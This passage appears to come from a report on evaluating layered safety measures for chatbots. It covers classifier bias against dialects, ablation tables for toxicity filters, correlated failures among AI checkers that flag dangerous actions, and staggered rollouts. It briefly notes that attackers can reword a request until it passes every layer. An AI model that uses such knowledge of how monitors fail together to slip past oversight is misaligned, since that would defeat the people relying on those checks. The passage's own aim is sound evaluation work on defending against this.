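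Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the toxicity classifiers' training data. Labellers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. And because much real abuse targets minorities, a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse. Welbl and colleagues saw this effect in their own results. Of the outputs the automated tool rated as toxic from their most heavily filtered model, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human raters judged that most outputs with very high toxicity scores after strong filtering were not toxic.

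Two layers trained on similar labels may wrongly block the same people. This overlap keeps the overall false alarm rate low, so the product looks better on average, but a small group gets most of the refusals.

Both studies used models much smaller than today's, so their figures don't show how a current chatbot treats these dialects. Newer work points to a related problem across languages. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that classifiers trained on English can miss harmful text in Hindi, and that filters on requests and answers may both fail on Telugu written in Latin letters. AfriGuard's tests showed a similar safety gap between English and African languages. A filter can be too strict with one group and too lax with another, so companies need to report misses and false alarms separately for each language and dialect.

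### What experts think of the combinations

Planners seldom have test results for a whole set of measures, so they often turn to expert judgement. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to rate 27 measures that developers could take against four broad risks, including discrimination and harm to democratic processes, and 76 replied. The table shows the share of respondents who agreed that a measure would be effective. Each range runs from the risk with the least agreement to the risk with the most.

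| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

Each expert also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together, and nearly two thirds of the experts included outside audits. The survey counted how often each measure appeared in these sets, but it did not cover how much risk a set would remove or which measures would fail together. The ten most popular measures might include several that depend on the same information from the same company.

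Like the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the survey by Uuk and colleagues records opinion and does not measure harm. It told experts to assume that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator was watching them. These assumptions make the measures easier to compare in principle but exclude most of the reasons they fail in practice. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who replied, so the survey may have missed some practical objections. The list also contained no changes to a product's interface, so the experts could not choose one.

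### Removing one layer at a time

Switching off one layer, leaving the others on and rerunning the same test shows directly what that layer contributes. Welbl and colleagues' results illustrate this for three methods, which they tested alone and in combination: the strict filter on training text, a filter that generates up to four continuations and looks for one with a low toxicity score, and the steering method that Xu and colleagues also tested. For each toxic prompt, the model wrote 25 continuations. The table shows how often the automated tool rated at least one of them as toxic.

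| Methods in use | At least one toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Steering | 76% |
| Training filter | 41% |
| Output filter | 31% |
| Training filter and steering | 37% |
| Output filter and steering | 23% |
| Training filter and output filter | 8% |
| All three | 8% |

Steering helps when used alone, but removing it from the full set of methods leaves the rate at 8%. Removing the training filter instead raises the rate to 23%, and removing the output filter raises it to 37%. A company that already had both filters would gain little from steering on this measure. On a second measure, the average of the highest toxicity scores, steering still lowered the score slightly, from 0.28 to 0.25.

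A layer's measured effect depends on which other layers are already in use. The training filter lowers the rate by 46 percentage points when used alone, but by only 23 points when the output filter is already running. A team choosing its first measure needs the 46-point figure, while a team running both filters needs the 23-point figure to decide whether to keep the training filter.

Removing one layer at a time can also mislead a team when two layers do the same job. Removing either one may change nothing because the other still does the job, and the team might conclude that it needs neither. Testers should also remove suspected substitutes together. Three layers have only eight combinations, but ten have 1,024, so a team with many layers will have to choose which combinations to test.

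Measuring a layer's accuracy on its own is a poor substitute for this test. Yang added rules that reduced the pattern filter's misses by a fifth. But when the filter was combined with any three of the four AI checkers, the new rules caught no additional cases, because the AI checkers already caught almost all the same ones.

To see such overlaps, testers need to record every layer's decision on every case, including cases an earlier layer blocked. They can then divide the rate at which two layers fail together by the rate expected if they failed independently, a comparison Ghanem recommends. A ratio of 1 means the layers fail independently. The ratio was about 4.7 for Yang's two AI checkers and about 0.9 for the AI checker and the pattern filter.

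Testers also have to decide how to count cases that software passes to a person. One of Yang's AI checkers flagged 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those count as caught and 9.8% if they count as missed. The lower figure is fair only if a competent reviewer will look at each case in time.

None of these figures cover attackers who adapt. Yang's test cases did not change in response to the checkers, but a fraudster can reword a request until it passes every layer, then reuse that wording thousands of times. Before relying on combined mitigations against fraud or propaganda, a company should have skilled people try to defeat all the layers at once.

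### Staggered rollout

Tests with prepared prompts show how a chatbot replies. To learn how a measure affects people, a company can introduce it to different groups of users at different times, in random order. The table shows a schedule for introducing a new measure to three groups.

| Group | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old version | New version | New version | New version |
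| B | Old version | Old version | New version | New version |
| C | Old version | Old version | Old version | New version |

In February and March, the company can compare people who have the measure with people who don't have it yet. If a celebrity's suicide leads to more conversations about the subject in March, the increase will appear in all three groups, so the company won't mistake it for an effect of the measure. The random order matters because a company that started with its most enthusiastic users would be comparing different kinds of people. If the company wants to test two measures, it has to introduce them on different schedules, or it won't be able to separate their effects.

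Withholding a crisis line from suicidal people to measure its effect would be wrong. A staggered rollout is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the new version is better. For example, researchers could compare a reply that begins with a phone number to one that begins with a question about whether the person has someone to talk to, as long as both include the number. An independent ethics board should approve the plan and be able to stop the test early.

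The choice of what to count matters as much as how the company divides the users. The company can easily count replies that follow its rules, but a suicidal person may receive such a reply and never call the crisis line. Better evidence would include whether people contacted a crisis service, how they were doing weeks later if they agreed to a survey, and whether anyone was hurt. The company should also look for harm caused by the mitigation, such as people who stop talking about their distress or teenagers who face violence after an alert.

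Serious harms are hard to study this way because they are rare. Suppose one user in 100,000 suffers a particular harm each month, and a new measure prevents a fifth of these cases. A company would need about 35 million users in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one month at the usual level of statistical significance. A few companies are large enough, but they would also need reliable information about what happened to users after those users closed the app. Smaller companies would have to pool their results or study something more common, such as calls to a crisis line, which would provide only indirect evidence about injuries and deaths.

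### Why a before-and-after figure can't credit one layer

Companies more often compare results from before and after a launch. OpenAI's estimate of 65% fewer inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm comes from such a comparison. It may well reflect a real improvement, but it doesn't show which part of the work was responsible.

Suppose a company retrains its model, adds an output filter and redesigns the screen in the same month, and harmful replies fall from 10% to 4%. The retraining may have caused the whole drop. Or the filter may have raised the rate by one percentage point while the other two changes together lowered it by seven. Users may also have started asking different questions. If the company changed the software that grades the replies, part of the drop may come from the grading.

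Before launch, a company can learn much about what each new layer contributes. It can keep a copy of the old system, run both versions on the same conversations with the same grader, and switch off each new layer in turn. Publishing those results along with the overall figure would let a planner at another company see which layer is worth copying.
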